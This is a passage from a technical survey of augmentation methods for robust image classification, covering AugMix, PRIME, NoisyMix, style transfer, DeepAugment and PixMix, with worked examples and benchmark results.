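| Blend with the original | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Solarising turned the whole row into a single shade, and no later rotation or change of contrast in the same chain could have brought the edge back. Each operation discards something, so in a long chain the losses accumulate, and the picture may no longer show the object that its label names. AugMix limits this damage by keeping the chains short and by mixing in the original image, which has an average weight of one half, compared with one sixth for each chain. Mixing in the original restores the edge in the last row of the table.

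The sharp edge has also become a gradual rise, as it would in a blurred photograph. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) found in *PRIME* that mixing shifted and sheared copies with the original often gives images that look like defocus or motion blur. AugMix can therefore produce something close to blur without a blur operation.

### The consistency loss

For each photograph, AugMix makes two independent mixed images and compares the network's predictions on all three versions. Write $M$ for the average of the three lists of class probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far they are from this average:

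$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{augmix1}}\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{augmix2}}\,\|\,M]\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]=\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/M_k)$, which is zero when the two lists are identical. Here is an example with three classes:

| Version | Class A | Class B | Class C | KL from the average |
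|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.092 |
| First mixed image | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.052 |
| Second mixed image | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.115 |
| Average $M$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

The mean of the three divergences is 0.086. With three versions, the mean can't exceed ln 3, about 1.10, which it reaches only if the model assigns full confidence to a different class for each version. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two predictions has no upper limit, so if training used it instead, one badly damaged image could dominate a training step.

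The full loss adds this term to the ordinary classification loss $L$, with a constant λ that sets its weight:

$$L(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_{\text{augmix1}};\,p_{\text{augmix2}})$$

The label $y$ appears only in the first part of the loss, with the prediction for the unaltered photograph. The mixed images affect training only through the comparison term, which would be zero even if the network made the same wrong prediction for all three images. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the loss with one mixed image, which worked less well, and with three, which added little.

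The consistency loss requires predictions for three versions of every image, so training takes about three times as much network computation per batch as the baseline. The image operations themselves add little computation. Modas and colleagues report that training with AugMix takes 1.20 times as long as standard training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This figure seems too low to include the extra predictions, and they left the consistency loss out of their own training on the full ImageNet dataset to save computation.

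### Results on corrupted images

On the CIFAR datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four kinds of network with the same AugMix settings throughout. The table gives the average error over all corruptions:

| Network | CIFAR-10-C, baseline → AugMix | CIFAR-100-C, baseline → AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 30.8% → 15.0% | 56.4% → 42.7% |
| DenseNet | 30.7% → 12.7% | 59.3% → 39.6% |
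| Wide ResNet | 26.9% → 11.2% | 53.3% → 35.9% |
| ResNeXt | 27.5% → 10.9% | 53.4% → 34.9% |
| Mean | 29.0% → 12.5% | 55.6% → 38.3% |

The best competing method on CIFAR-10-C, Mixup, had a mean error of 23.5%. Mixup blends two different photographs and also blends their labels.

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a Wide ResNet and four random initializations in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022). AugMix lowered error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.0% to 10.9%, almost exactly as it had in the original experiment.

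On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%. The corruption error fell for all 15 corruptions, most for contrast (from 79% to 58%) and motion blur (from 84% to 66%). Error on fog, which noise training often increased, fell from 75% to 67%. Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix for 180 passes through the data and don't mention extending the baseline's training, so longer training may account for part of the gain. AutoAugment without the overlapping operations reached 72.7%, also after 180 passes.

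The mean flip rate on ImageNet-P, which measures how often predictions change between nearly identical frames, fell from 57.2% to 37.4%. The test's ten perturbations include shifts and rotations, which AugMix also uses in training. The flip rate fell by about 20 points on average for these two, and by about as much for noise, blur, snow and brightness, which AugMix does not use, so the overlap doesn't explain the improvement. The consistency loss directly penalises changes in prediction, so one would expect a large gain in stability.

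Later measurements of AugMix's gain on ImageNet-C differ. Modas and colleagues reported an mCE of 65.3% for a publicly available AugMix model, compared with 76.7% for a standard ResNet-50. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had the same baseline mCE but measured 72.8% with AugMix, a gain only about a third as large. TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image, did better in their comparison, at 70.3%. The comparison somewhat favours TrivialAugment because it draws on AutoAugment's full list of operations, including the contrast and brightness operations that AugMix avoids. Still, AugMix's lead over simpler random augmentation seems to depend on training details.

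### What variety, mixing and the loss each add

Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of AugMix and retrained the Wide ResNet each time:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain and the consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains without the loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains and the loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

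Most of AugMix's improvement on CIFAR-10-C comes from variety, since a single random chain per image accounts for 9.9 points of the 15.7-point drop in error. Mixing chains lowers the error by another 3.9 points without the consistency loss and 3.5 with it. The loss lowers the error by 2.3 points without mixing and 1.9 with mixing, so the two components work almost independently. On CIFAR-100-C they reinforce each other, and the loss lowers the error by 2.8 points without mixing but 3.9 with mixing.

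Random chains account for a smaller share of the gain on ImageNet. Alone, they lowered the mCE by 4.5 points, from 80.6% to 76.1%, while mixing and the loss lowered it by another 7.7 points. AutoAugment, which uses optimised combinations of operations, beat random chains on ImageNet but did much worse than them on CIFAR-10-C, with an error of 23.9% on the same Wide ResNet. The claim that random variety matters more than careful selection therefore holds for CIFAR but not for ImageNet.

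More mixing does not always help, since the error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3% when Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup. They suggest that the cause may be "manifold intrusion", in which a mixed image resembles a class other than its label, but they did not test this.

Soklaski and colleagues varied the list of operations. With only the five that move pixels, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 15.2%, compared with 10.9% for all nine. They then added to the nine the operations that AugMix leaves out and that overlap with the test corruptions, namely brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness. The error stayed at 10.9% on CIFAR-10-C and fell from 36.3% to 35.5% on CIFAR-100-C. Leaving these operations out therefore raised AugMix's error very little, and its CIFAR results do not depend on exposure to the test corruptions during training.

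Hendrycks and colleagues used the frequency heat map introduced by Yin and colleagues and found that AugMix made a CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive to middle and high frequencies while keeping it robust at low ones. Soklaski and colleagues added single waves at half the strength Yin and colleagues had used. AugMix reduced the average error over all waves from the baseline's 46% to 28%, but the most harmful wave still caused an error of 83%. Adding random waves to AugMix's list of operations lowered the average error to 9% and the worst case to 15%. It also lowered error on CIFAR-10-C from 10.9% to 9.9%.

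### PRIME: random filters, warps and colour changes

PRIME, by Modas and colleagues, keeps AugMix's chains and mixing but replaces its nine hand-picked operations with three broad families of random transformations.

The spectral transformation passes the image through a random filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours:

$$\omega(x) = x * (\delta + \omega')$$

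The asterisk stands for filtering, δ leaves the image unchanged, and ω′ is a 3 × 3 grid of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Depending on those numbers, the filter may smooth the image, sharpen it or change its contrast.

The spatial transformation moves each pixel by a small amount that varies smoothly over the image, as if someone had printed the picture on rubber and stretched it unevenly:

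$$\tau(x)(r) = x\bigl(r + \tau'(r)\bigr)$$

The displacement τ′ is a sum of sine waves with random heights, and it is zero at the borders.

The colour transformation changes each pixel according to its own value:

$$\gamma(x)(r) = x(r) + \sum_{n} \beta_n \sin\bigl(\pi n\,x(r)\bigr)$$

The heights $\beta_n$ are random, and on ImageNet $n$ goes up to 500. When $n$ is that large, nearly equal pixels can change by very different amounts, so a smooth patch of sky can become speckled. For $n$ = 500, a pixel of 0.500 stays the same because sin(250π) is 0, while a pixel of 0.501 changes by the full $\beta_n$ because sin(250.5π) is 1.

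For each family, Modas and colleagues derived the maximum-entropy distribution, the most varied one possible within set limits on strength and smoothness. They chose the limits by eye to keep the object recognisable. As in AugMix, there are three chains of up to three transformations each. A single Dirichlet draw weights the three results and the original, so the original's average share is one quarter instead of the one half in AugMix.

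To measure what each family of transformations adds, Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 without the consistency loss. Accuracy on corrupted images was 49.7% for the baseline, 53.8% with spatial transformations, 59.9% with colour, 64.1% with spectral, and 68.8% with all three. Colour transformations alone raised accuracy on noise from 27.3% to 67.4%. With the consistency loss, PRIME reached 71.6% on this test, and AugMix 60.7%. PRIME's lead was smaller on CIFAR-10-C (89.8% against 88.6%) and CIFAR-100-C (68.2% against 64.9%).

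Modas and colleagues attribute PRIME's lead to the similarity between its images and the test corruptions. They made 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 photographs, then found the version closest to each corrupted copy of the same photograph, measuring distance with another network's internal features. The average distance was 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0077 for PRIME. Without mixing, the averages rose to 0.0206 and 0.0106, respectively. This similarity explains the higher scores well, but it also makes them weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. PRIME complies with the ban on training with the test corruptions because it adds no noise as such, but its colour changes can look much like noise.

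### NoisyMix: mixing and noise inside the network

NoisyMix keeps AugMix's operations and its consistency loss, and adds noise and the blending of different photographs. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, apply both additions either to the input pixels or to the values that the network computes in its hidden layers. For two training examples $x$ and $x'$, the blend is

$$M_{\lambda,\xi}(x,x') = (1+\sigma_1\xi^{\text{mult}})\odot\bigl(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x'\bigr)+\sigma_2\xi^{\text{add}}$$

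Here λ is a random share, not the weight of AugMix's loss. The two ξ terms are random noise, and σ₁ and σ₂ set their strength. One term multiplies the values and the other is added to them. The symbol ⊙ means to multiply value by value. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat has the target label "0.7 dog, 0.3 cat".

The network learns to predict these blended labels from blends of the original photographs. The consistency loss compares its predictions on a blend of two original photographs with its predictions on a blend of their AugMix versions, mixed in the same proportions. Erichson and colleagues also proved that, for small amounts of mixing and noise, minimising this loss approximately limits the worst error that small changes to the input can cause. Their proof covers only two classes and mixing at the input, so it supports the design but doesn't explain the results on real networks.

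On CIFAR-100-C, a Wide ResNet reached 66.7% accuracy with AugMix and 71.9% with NoisyMix. Blending photographs and features without adding noise gave 69.3%, and adding noise without blending gave 66.7%, the same as AugMix. Blending helped here, but Hendrycks and colleagues saw a loss when they combined AugMix with Mixup. The two experiments used different datasets and blended at different places in the network, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

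*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) also suggests that noise alone has a small effect. It reports that adding impulse noise to AugMix training lowered the error on each ImageNet-C corruption by between 0.5 and 1.9 points, with the smallest reduction on impulse noise itself.

PRIME and NoisyMix both improve on AugMix mainly where the test images are noisy. Erichson and colleagues trained NoisyMix with Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions, and therefore also reported results without the three noise types. The same split is possible for PRIME from its accuracy on each corruption. All the networks below are ResNet-50s, and PRIME had no consistency loss:

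| Method | All 15 ImageNet-C corruptions | Three noise types | Other 12 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.2% | 26.7% | 42.3% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 39.8% | 50.5% |
| NoisyMix | 52.3% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| PRIME | 55.0% | 61.1% | 53.4% |

PRIME is 21 points better than AugMix on noise and 3 points better on the other corruptions, while NoisyMix is 13 points better on noise and 2 points better on the others. AugMix is the best of the three on motion blur, with 53.5% accuracy against 52.2% for NoisyMix and 48.4% for PRIME, probably because its shifts and shears imitate that blur well. PRIME's mCE is 57.5%, compared with 65.3% for AugMix. NoisyMix is also more stable than AugMix on ImageNet-P, where Erichson and colleagues measured mean flip rates of 28.5% for NoisyMix and 37.6% for AugMix.

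Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, confirmed the gain on CIFAR-100-C. NoisyMix raised accuracy from the baseline's 49.4% to 71.6%, but they found its confidence badly calibrated. According to Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, NoisyMix led the public RobustBench leaderboard for corrupted CIFAR images. Their method, which adds computer-generated training images repainted in the style of artworks, reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C.

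## How style transfer and DeepAugment make new training images

AugMix alters photographs with simple operations such as rotation and posterising. Style transfer and DeepAugment pass each photograph through a neural network that redraws it. Style transfer makes the photograph look like a painting, while DeepAugment randomly damages the network, which distorts its output. Both methods change an object's surface much more than its outline. The original argument for this was that classifiers rely too heavily on texture.

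### The texture-bias hypothesis

A photograph of a cat shows a shape, such as the outline of the ears and back, and a texture, the fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people recognise them by shape. Noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave the overall shape visible, so the hypothesis would explain why people cope with corruptions better than networks do.

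The main test used 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a network answers "cat" for 20 such images, "elephant" for 60 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. Shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

The preference for texture is not built into the networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on large letters made of small letters, and the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Part of the texture bias comes from random cropping, which often leaves a patch of fur without the outline of the animal. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's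 shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training together raised it to 62.2%, without any style transfer.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture-bias hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in the conflicting images often covers the background as well as the object, and that it contains contours of the second object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

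Burgert and colleagues removed one visual cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy ResNet-50 kept. It kept 80% when a filter smoothed away texture but preserved edges. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. They concluded that such networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the contours of parts.

These percentages make the comparison look more decisive than it is, because the two treatments differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. People kept 98% of their accuracy with the filter and 76% with the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the network was more fragile than people under both treatments. The dispute is therefore mainly over which local cues networks use. On both accounts, an ordinary ResNet-50 relies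 on local detail more than people do.

### Stylized ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized ImageNet to try to make networks use shape instead of texture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur might have the brushstrokes of a landscape painting, so texture no longer indicates the class, but the large contours mostly survive.

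The repainting method, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), works on feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one of a network's filters responds at each position in the image. The average μ and standard deviation σ of a map describe how strong and how variable a visual pattern is over the whole image, which captures much of its style. AdaIN replaces the photograph's values with those of the painting:

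$$\hat{X} = \sigma_{\text{painting}}\,\frac{X-\mu_{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_{\text{photo}}}+\mu_{\text{painting}}$$

For example, a map with the values 1, 3, 1 and 3 has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the painting's average is 10 and its standard deviation is 4, the map becomes 6, 14, 6 and 14. The high and low responses stay where they were, which preserves the layout, but their average and standard deviation now match the painting's. A second network then turns the altered maps back into an image.

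To check that texture alone was no longer enough to classify the stylized images, Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets, networks that add up evidence from only small patches of an image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on Stylized ImageNet. The same measure fell much less for an ordinary ResNet-50, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

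Training on Stylized ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, but it also raised the mCE slightly, from 76.7% to 77.3%. The network did better on noise but much worse on brightness changes, and it was also less accurate on ordinary photographs. Training on stylised and ordinary images together lowered the mCE to 69.3%, with improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. When Geirhos and colleagues then trained this network further on ordinary images alone, the mCE rose to 73.8%, undoing more than half of the gain.

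### Whether shape bias causes the robustness

Stylised training makes networks rely more on shape and shows them objects with far more varied surfaces. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects by training networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of an image's contours. Edge maps keep shape and remove texture, but they add no variety of style.

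They used a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes. Each network except the baseline trained first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs. All the networks ended with a clean accuracy of about 87%. The second and third columns count answers on 100 images with conflicting cues:

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
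|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps produced a stronger shape bias than training on stylised photographs but did not improve robustness. The most robust network had a fairly weak shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles cause the robustness and that the shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

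Another experiment started with a network trained on ordinary photographs. Adjusting only the scale and shift parameters of its normalisation layers, using images with Gaussian blur, raised its accuracy on that blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. This suggests that an ordinary network already computes features that survive blur but gives them too little weight.

Shape bias may matter more for drawings than for corruptions, since drawings often have little texture. The augmentations that Hermann and colleagues tested raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of hand-drawn sketches, from 22.4% to 29.8%, while shape bias rose from 19.5% to 36.1%. Further changes raised shape bias to 62.2% but sketch accuracy only to 30.5%.

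### How DeepAugment distorts images

If variety is what matters, there is no need to borrow styles from paintings. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gets its variety by interfering with networks that take an image in and produce an image. They used two existing networks. CAE is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a shorter code and reconstructs the image from it. EDSR is a super-resolution network, which enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail. Left alone, either network would return a picture close to its input. DeepAugment works as follows:

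1. Load the network's trained weights and apply a random selection of distortions to them, such as reversing their signs, setting them to zero or transposing the filters.
2. Pass a clean training image through the network. Between layers, distort the activations (the values that the layers pass on) with another random selection, such as reversing the signs of some values, flipping the maps, applying an extra convolution or dropping values.
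3. Save the output with the original image's label.
4. Move on to the next image. With a probability of 5%, reload the trained weights and draw a new selection of weight distortions. One selection therefore serves about 20 images on average, while the activation distortions change with every image.

Each network processes all of ImageNet once and produces one distorted copy. The classifier trains on the two copies and the originals together. The copies are fixed, whereas AugMix makes new alterations every time it loads an image.

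A simplified example shows why such crude interference can still give a recognisable picture. An edge-sharpening layer receives a row of four pixels with values 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.80. It leaves the two end pixels alone and adds to each middle pixel half the difference between that pixel and the average of its two neighbours. The result is 0.20, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.80, a sharper edge. Reversing the sign of the added part gives 0.20, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.80, a blurred edge in the same place. Real networks have many layers, so their distortions are more complicated, and the published examples include changes of colour and texture that no single filter could make.

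Hendrycks and colleagues describe DeepAugment's distortions as disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions. This is true of the operations, since none is a blur or noise function, but their outputs may still resemble some corruptions, as the example shows for blur.

They also trained classifiers with each network's images separately:

| Training | mCE on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
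| Baseline ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepAugment with EDSR only | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| DeepAugment with CAE only | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| DeepAugment with both | 60.4% | 57.8% |

EDSR helps more with corruptions, and CAE helps more with renditions. Some of the difference on ImageNet-C comes from pixelation and JPEG compression. EDSR lowered the corruption error for pixelation from 77% to 46%, while CAE lowered it only to 63%. For JPEG compression, EDSR lowered the error from 77% to 67%, but CAE, itself a compression network, didn't lower it (78%). Using both networks works better than using either one on both tests, but it also gives the classifier twice as many distorted images, so the benefit may come partly from the extra images. The experiment compares networks, not individual distortions, so it doesn't show which distortions matter.

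### Noise2Net

CAE and EDSR have both learned from many images what pictures look like. To find out whether DeepAugment needs this knowledge, Hendrycks and colleagues built Noise2Net, a network with random weights and no training at all. It consists of four blocks in a row, each of which computes

$$\mathrm{Block}(x)=x+\varepsilon\,f_\Theta(x)$$

Here $f_\Theta$ is a small stack of convolutions with random weights Θ, and ε sets the strength of the distortion. ε is drawn at random between 0.375 and 0.75. The sharpening layer in the example above has the same form, with ε = 0.5 and a hand-chosen filter instead of a random one. The object usually stays visible because each block adds its distortion to $x$ rather than replacing $x$. PRIME's random filters are a one-layer version of this.

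Noise2Net draws new weights for every batch of training images and new filter sizes for every pass through the data. Hendrycks and colleagues could not run CAE and EDSR during training because every image in a batch would have received the same distortion. Noise2Net uses grouped convolutions to apply a different random filter to each image in a batch at the same time, so it needs no stored copies of the dataset.

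Noise2Net reduced the error on ImageNet-R to 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for DeepAugment with CAE and EDSR. The difference is too small to rank them, but it shows that a distorting network doesn't have to be trained on images. Random filtering that leaves the object recognisable is enough to get the same gain on renditions. Noise2Net's distortions were new each time, which may have made up for their lack of realism. Training on images from all three networks lowered the error to 56.0%, so the random network adds something the trained ones don't.

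### Results on corruptions and renditions

*The Many Faces of Robustness* compares these methods with simpler noise training, with a larger network and with more training data. In the table, the third and fourth columns split the mCE into the three noise corruptions and the other 12. All rows are for ResNet-50 except the one for ResNet-152, which has 60 million weights instead of 25.5 million:

| Method | mCE | Noise | Other corruptions | Error on ImageNet-R |
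|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.7% | 82% | 76% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 68.3% | 51% | 73% | 62.1% |
| Style transfer | 69.3% | 67% | 70% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 65.3% | 67% | 65% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4% | 49% | 63% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6% | 45% | 56% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3% | 74% | 68% | 58.7% |
| Ten times more labelled data | 65.8% | 63% | 67% | 62.8% |

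DeepAugment's lead over AugMix on ImageNet-C comes mostly from noise, where it is 18 points better. On the other 12 corruptions it is only 2 points better, and AugMix does better on motion blur, zoom blur and contrast. The two methods complement each other, lowering the error on these 12 corruptions by about 20 points when combined, compared with 12 for DeepAugment alone and 11 for AugMix alone.

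The pattern on renditions is similar. DeepAugment alone lowers the ImageNet-R error by 6.1 points and AugMix alone lowers it by 5.0. Together they lower it by 10.7, almost the sum of the two, which suggests that the network learns different things from each method.

Training on speckle noise greatly reduced errors on noisy images but lowered the error on renditions by only 1.8 points. Adversarial training raised the rendition error to 68.6%. More varied alterations worked better, which fits the finding of Mummadi and colleagues that the gains from stylisation come from variety of appearance. Hendrycks and colleagues interpreted the ImageNet-R results as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, because renditions have unusual textures and diverse augmentation distorts textures. The results fit both explanations, since none of these experiments varied texture while keeping the amount of variety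 the same.

Style transfer trains on the styles of paintings, and ImageNet-R includes paintings, but AugMix and DeepAugment reach about the same error without using any artworks. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require training on artworks. The gains don't extend to every change of setting, as none of the augmentations helped much with storefronts photographed in a different country.

ResNet-152 also had a lower ImageNet-R error, 58.7%, which is close to the result of any single augmentation on the smaller network. On ImageNet-C, using the larger network helped less than AugMix or DeepAugment. Augmentation can also improve a larger network. Training with both DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the ImageNet-R error of ResNeXt-101, which has 88 million weights, from 57.5% to 47.9%.

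The row with ten times more data is for a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled images in some 21,000 classes. Pretraining helped with corruptions about as much as AugMix did, but it lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points. This suggests that more images do little for renditions unless they add the right kind of variety.

The best ResNet-50 in the table misclassifies more than half of the renditions but only 8.0% of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

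### The comparison with 1,000 times more data

The abstract of *The Many Faces of Robustness* states that the new method outperforms models pretrained on 1,000 times more labelled data. The comparison is with a ResNeXt-101 that first trained on about a billion Instagram images, with their hashtags as labels, and then on ImageNet. The outcome depends on the test:

| ResNeXt-101 training | mCE on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R |
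|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7% | 24.2% |
| ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5% | 47.9% |

The claim holds on ImageNet-C, where the augmented network did better than the Instagram model on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except fog and brightness. It depends on using the large network as well as both augmentations, since a ResNet-50 with both had an mCE of 53.6%, slightly worse than the Instagram model's. The claim fails on ImageNet-R, where the augmented network made about twice as many errors as the Instagram model.

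Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the Instagram model had an advantage on ImageNet-R because artistic renditions are common on Instagram but rare in ImageNet. They could not examine the Instagram images to check whether the model had already seen renditions.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested the same suspicion on LAION, a web collection that researchers can inspect. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers so that 98% of the images accepted as renditions were correct, and found that at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION, or about 16 million images, are renditions. The same procedure gave at least 0.4% for ImageNet.

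They then trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, on equally large sets of 57 million images. The test results are averages over five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions, one of which is ImageNet-R:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
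| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. Putting renditions back recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy without increasing the number of images (middle row). The drop in accuracy relative to a random sample of the same size was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

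This experiment used LAION and CLIP, so it doesn't measure how much exposure to renditions helped the Instagram model, but it makes that exposure a likely explanation for much of the model's lead on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R may largely test web-trained models on a familiar kind of image. It remains a much stricter test for networks trained only on ImageNet, although even ImageNet contains at least about 5,000 renditions that the annotators missed.

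## How PixMix mixes fractals into training images

PixMix blends unrelated pictures into training photographs, whereas AugMix and DeepAugment make each new training image from the photograph alone. Many of the added pictures are fractals, which are patterns with similar detail at every magnification. The photograph keeps its label, so a dog overlaid with a fractal is still labeled "dog".

### Structure and noise

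In *PixMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that earlier augmentations made images different, for example by shifting them, or more random, by adding noise, but added little structure. They distinguish two kinds of complexity. Descriptive complexity is the amount of information needed to reproduce an image exactly. Pure noise has the most, because knowing some of its pixels doesn't help predict the rest. Structural complexity is the degree of organisation in an image, and noise has very little.

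A few lines of code can draw the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal, yet the picture contains curls and branches at every scale. For each point $c$ of the plane, the program starts with $z=0$ and repeatedly replaces $z$ with $z^2+c$. It then colours the point according to how fast $z$ grows.

Hendrycks and colleagues also note that people may recognise scenes by regularities in their contours, such as length, curvature and the angles at which lines meet. Fractals have some of these regularities, and random noise almost never does. Presumably, a network must learn which contours belong to a dog to recognise it in an image mixed with a fractal, but only has to ignore grain if the image is mixed with noise.

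PixMix takes its extra pictures from a mixing set of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations. The fractals are colour images that people designed and posted on DeviantArt, an art-sharing site. A feature visualisation is a picture that an algorithm has optimised to activate one unit of a trained network as strongly as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs from the early layers of several networks.

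### The algorithm

For each training photograph, PixMix takes these steps:

1. Start with the photograph or, with a probability of one half, a version altered by one random operation such as rotation or posterising.
2. Draw a number of mixing rounds from 0 to 4, all equally likely.
3. In each round, pick a second picture, which is either a newly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the mixing set, with equal probability.
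4. Combine the current image with the second picture by adding or multiplying, again with equal probability, and cut off any values below 0 or above 1.
5. Train on the result with the photograph's original label.

PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix*, which adapts the original program, gives the exact formulas. For a pixel $x$ of the current image and the matching pixel $y$ of the second picture, with weights $a$ and $b$, they are

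$$x_{\text{add}}=\tfrac12\bigl[a(2x-1)+b(2y-1)+1\bigr],\qquad x_{\text{mult}}=\tfrac12\,(2x)^a(2y)^b$$

Because of the rescaling, a mid-grey (0.5) pixel in the fractal has no effect in either formula. Darker and lighter fractal pixels shift the image's pixel values in opposite directions.

The weights $a$ and $b$ come from Beta distributions. With the CIFAR settings, in half of the rounds $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.75, while $b$ averages 0.25. In the other half, $a$ averages 1.25 and $b$ is negative, averaging −0.25, which mixes in the second picture as a photographic negative. Unlike AugMix's weights, which always sum to one, PixMix's can sum to more or less than one, but Ahmad, Morle and Rahimi (2025) note in *LayerMix* that they sum to one on average.

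The next table applies single rounds to a row of two dark and two light pixels:

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fractal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Adding, $a$ = 0.8, $b$ = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Multiplying, $a$ = 0.8, $b$ = 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Adding, $a$ = 1.2, $b$ = −0.3 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

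For the first pixel, adding gives ½[0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 0.8 + 1] = 0.38, and multiplying gives ½ × 0.4^0.8 × 1.8^0.3 = 0.29. The edge between the second and third pixels remains in every result, but the fractal has made the two flat areas uneven.

With these probabilities, one training image in ten stays unaltered, and only about 61% contain anything from the mixing set. The rest of the variety comes from altered copies of the original photograph.

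PixMix can keep a single label for each image because a fractal belongs to no class, whereas Mixup blends two training photographs and therefore their labels too. Ahmad and colleagues add that mixing in a fractal is unlikely to make the image resemble another class, which is a risk with Mixup.

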